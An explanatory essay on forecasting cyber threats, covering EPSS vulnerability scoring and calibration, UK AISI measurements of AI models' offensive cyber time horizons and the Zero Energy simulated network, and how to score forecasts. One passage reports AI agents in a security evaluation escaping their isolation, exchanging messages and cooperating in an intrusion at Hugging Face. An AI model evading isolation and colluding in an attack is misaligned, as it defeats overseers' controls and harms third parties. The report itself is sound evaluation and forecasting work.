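Forecasts about flaws in ordinary software have a better record. CVE, a public catalogue of these vulnerabilities, has more than 318,000 entries, and few companies can promptly fix every one that affects them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps them choose which to fix. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores. Its *The EPSS Model* defines each score as the probability that somebody will observe attackers exploiting the vulnerability in the next 30 days.

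EPSS is a model trained on information about each vulnerability, such as whether anyone has published code that exploits it, and on daily records of attacks. It learns how the two are related and calculates new scores every day. Security companies supply some of the data.

The scores are easy to confuse with their percentiles. GitHub (2024) describes a vulnerability with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The score means that exploitation is very likely within 30 days, while the percentile means that 95% of other vulnerabilities have lower scores. Attackers leave most vulnerabilities alone in any given month, so one with a fairly high percentile may still be unlikely to be exploited.

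The probability also refers to exploitation anywhere, not at a particular company. And low scores add up. If a company has 200 unpatched vulnerabilities with a score of 1% each, it should expect attackers to exploit about two of them somewhere in the next 30 days. If the 200 outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$$

These calculations work only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that attackers go on to exploit about 1% of the vulnerabilities scored at 1%, about 30% of those scored at 30%, and so on. An analyst can check this by grouping vulnerabilities by score and counting how many in each group are exploited over the next 30 days.

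A company that only wants to know what to patch first needs a good ranking more than exact probabilities. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* describes the usual measures. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the company had marked for patching, efficiency is the share of those marked that attackers exploited, and effort is the amount of patching work. Suppose attackers will exploit 25 of a company's 1,000 vulnerabilities next month. If the company patches the 50 with the highest scores, and 15 of the 25 are among them, its coverage is 60% and its efficiency is 30%. If it patches the top 200, and 22 of the 25 are among them, coverage rises to 88% but efficiency falls to 11%. F5 Labs, which supplies data to EPSS, shows this trade-off for all thresholds on one graph.

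Empirical Security (2026), the company that trains EPSS, announced the model's fifth version on 13 May. *EPSS V5 Is Here* rates the quality of the model's ranking with a single score, on which a perfect model would get 1 and random guessing about 0.025. On data from 4 May 2026, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514. A company that instead patched everything with a severity rating of 7 or more out of 10 would have to patch over half of all published vulnerabilities, most of which attackers never use.

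This is good evidence that EPSS is far better than guessing, but the figures come from its makers and from a single date. They also measure only the ranking. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong. Empirical Security reports that it improved calibration but gives no figure.

A tougher test would compare EPSS with a rule that predicts attackers will keep exploiting whatever they exploited last month. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. If most of these are the same from month to month, a list of last month's vulnerabilities might do nearly as well as EPSS. The useful part of the forecast would then be the vulnerabilities that attackers were about to start exploiting, and scoring those separately would show how well EPSS predicts them.

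Outsiders can check the published EPSS scores but not much of the work behind them. In guidance from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, a member of the EPSS interest group complained that members could see no more of the process than any visitor to the website. The member also warned that the companies donating the data could stop.

### What EPSS cannot score

EPSS can't score an unpublished flaw because the flaw has no catalogue entry for the model to use. Past attacks that used the flaw aren't in the training data under any name, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. At best, a model could estimate how many unknown flaws attackers will use next year, or which types of software will contain them, but a company couldn't use that to decide what to patch.

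Even for published flaws, an EPSS score forecasts only whether somebody will observe exploitation. If attackers use a flaw against just a few chosen targets, and none of the data suppliers notices, EPSS will count it as unused. Attackers who exploit a flaw within hours of publication may also do damage before a company can act on the flaw's first daily score.

Many break-ins don't need a software flaw. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password, for example, may never exploit a vulnerability listed in the CVE catalogue. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Britain's NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services.

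### How quickly attackers' tools improve

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure what AI models could do for an attacker. It gives models tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, here 80%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

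If time horizons double every $d$ months, a horizon of $h_0$ grows after $t$ months to

$$h(t)=h_0\,2^{t/d}$$

In December 2025 the UK's science ministry, DSIT, published an estimate by the AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems could complete was doubling roughly every eight months (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, dates that estimate to November 2025 and adds a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. It also reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

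The horizons implied by the estimates diverge quickly. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of eight months gives a horizon of about two hours after two years, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives more than nine hours.

AISI warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction, and anyone who had used it as one would have been wrong about the new models. The measurement was also reaching its limits. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had capped how much text each model could process per task, and without the cap the success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

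The measured horizon depends heavily on the size of that cap. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, this time measured at 50% reliability, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its allowance was five times as large. A forecast of what attackers can do therefore also has to include how much they will spend.

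AISI made a clearer forecast about Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building. Zero Energy had stronger security than earlier networks of this kind and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models solved it in every completed run.

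GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The prediction failed on a somewhat easier test than AISI had planned. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though it did not give them login details. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the public versions would get into a defended company's network.

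CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. Consistent underestimates should be easier to correct than random errors, but AISI's corrections were too small.

Tests of single agents can also miss threats from many agents acting together. In August 2026 METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part during a security evaluation. They were supposed to work in isolation, but had found a way to exchange messages and cooperate. A time horizon for one agent would have been little help in forecasting this.

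### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A security forecast can change what it predicts, because attackers and defenders can read it and act on it. EPSS scores, for example, are free to everyone. Suppose most companies patch only vulnerabilities with scores above 10%, and an attacker can exploit one with a score of 30% or another with a score of 2%. The second will stay unpatched on more computers, so the attacker may prefer it. If enough attackers did this, low scores would underestimate the risk of exploitation.

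The daily updates limit this problem, because the score should rise once somebody observes the attacks, but the first victims would get no warning. Publishing a high score might also lead security companies to watch for attacks on that vulnerability and so observe more of them, which could make the forecast come true. A test of ranking accuracy can't separate these effects from ordinary forecasting errors.

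Attackers can react even more directly to a malware detector. Bošanský and colleagues point out that malware writers can often test new files against the current version, so the next wave of malware depends on the detector in use. This weakens their own results, because the malware in their test was a response to the products of 2018 and 2019, and nobody had a chance to respond to the GAN-trained detector. If Avast had installed it, malware writers might have made different changes from the ones it was trained to detect.

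Defenders react to warnings too. If the NCSC warns of an attack on power stations and their owners close the openings it expected attackers to use, the attack may never happen. The warning would then look like a false alarm even though it had worked. Judging it fairly would require an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### Too few cases to check

Checking EPSS is relatively easy because it makes hundreds of thousands of forecasts, and thousands of the vulnerabilities it scores are attacked every month. Forecasts of national emergencies are harder to check because there are far fewer events to compare them with. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. If such incidents were independent and their underlying rate stayed at 80 a year, the annual count would still fall anywhere between about 62 and 98 in most years, so even a rise of 15 would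 be weak evidence of a worsening threat.

Successful attacks on critical infrastructure are rarer still. Suppose one forecaster expects a certain kind of attack every two years on average and another expects one every four. The chance of two years without an attack is 37% if the first is right and 61% if the second is. The chance of exactly one attack in that time is 37% and 30% respectively. Either result would be little evidence of which forecaster is right.

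Vague forecasts are harder to check. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports that in May 2025 an NCSC director described a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years. It is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove him wrong. The agency's November 2026 forecast is better because it specifies an event and a date. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware involving AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. "AI-powered" still needs to be defined before the forecast can be judged.

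### What attackers keep doing

Attackers keep using old methods from year to year because they still work. The NCSC expects AI to increase the number of incidents mainly by helping attackers find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. Recent attacks fit this view. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of which exploited a new vulnerability. The attackers used common tools, but could use them faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before.

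Broad forecasts can be useful even when specific ones fail. A company can expect attackers to try stolen passwords, phishing and exposed services next year without knowing who they will be or when they will come. This forecast is likely to be right partly because its categories are so broad. "Attacks on public-facing applications" includes attacks through flaws that nobody has discovered yet, so a company could correctly expect such attacks and still miss one that uses an unknown flaw.

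The Zero Energy result is a reason not to rely too heavily on attackers reusing known methods. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. If criminals get similar models, new methods could become easier to develop and more common.

Forecasters can also estimate how long it will take criminals to get such models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the gap holds, a downloadable model should match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects downloadable models to reach this level of ability during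 2027. Researchers can check this forecast within months by running the same tests on new downloadable models.

### Scoring forecasts against a simple guess

To find out which forecasts deserve trust, forecasters would have to publish them with dates, probabilities and a rule for deciding what happened, then compare their record with a simple alternative. A common measure is the Brier score,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

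where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

A low Brier score is easy to get when events are rare. In the earlier example, attackers exploited 25 of a company's 1,000 vulnerabilities. A forecaster who gave every vulnerability a probability of zero would score 0.025, which looks excellent, and one who gave each a probability of 2.5% would score 0.0244. A model that gave 30% to the 50 vulnerabilities it ranked highest, of which attackers exploited 15, and about 1% to the rest would score 0.0204. That is a useful 16% improvement on giving every vulnerability 2.5%, but it is hard to see from the raw scores.

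The simple alternative should be one that a sensible person might use. For a detector, it could be the assumption that next month's miss rate will equal the latest measured one. For vulnerabilities, it could be last month's list of exploited ones, and for AI models, the current doubling time. AISI could also publish, before each test, the probability that a new model will complete it. Its incorrect prediction about Zero Energy had a clear outcome and a deadline but no probability, so readers can't tell how confident AISI was.

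Forecasters could keep some predictions secret until the date they cover has passed, so that attackers and defenders couldn't react to them. If they published a cryptographic fingerprint of each prediction at the start, a short code calculated from its text, they could later prove that they hadn't changed it. Comparing secret forecasts with public ones of the same kind might show how much people react to publication. Withholding an urgent warning would be irresponsible, so this would suit routine forecasts, such as the expected number of attacks on a group of lesser-known vulnerabilities.

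For vulnerabilities, a year of monthly comparisons would probably be enough to see whether a model beats last month's list. The comparison would take longer for detectors, because reliable labels arrive late and each forecast covers a month. For a kind of attack that happens once every few years, it could take decades, and by then the attackers, the software and the forecasting method would all have changed.
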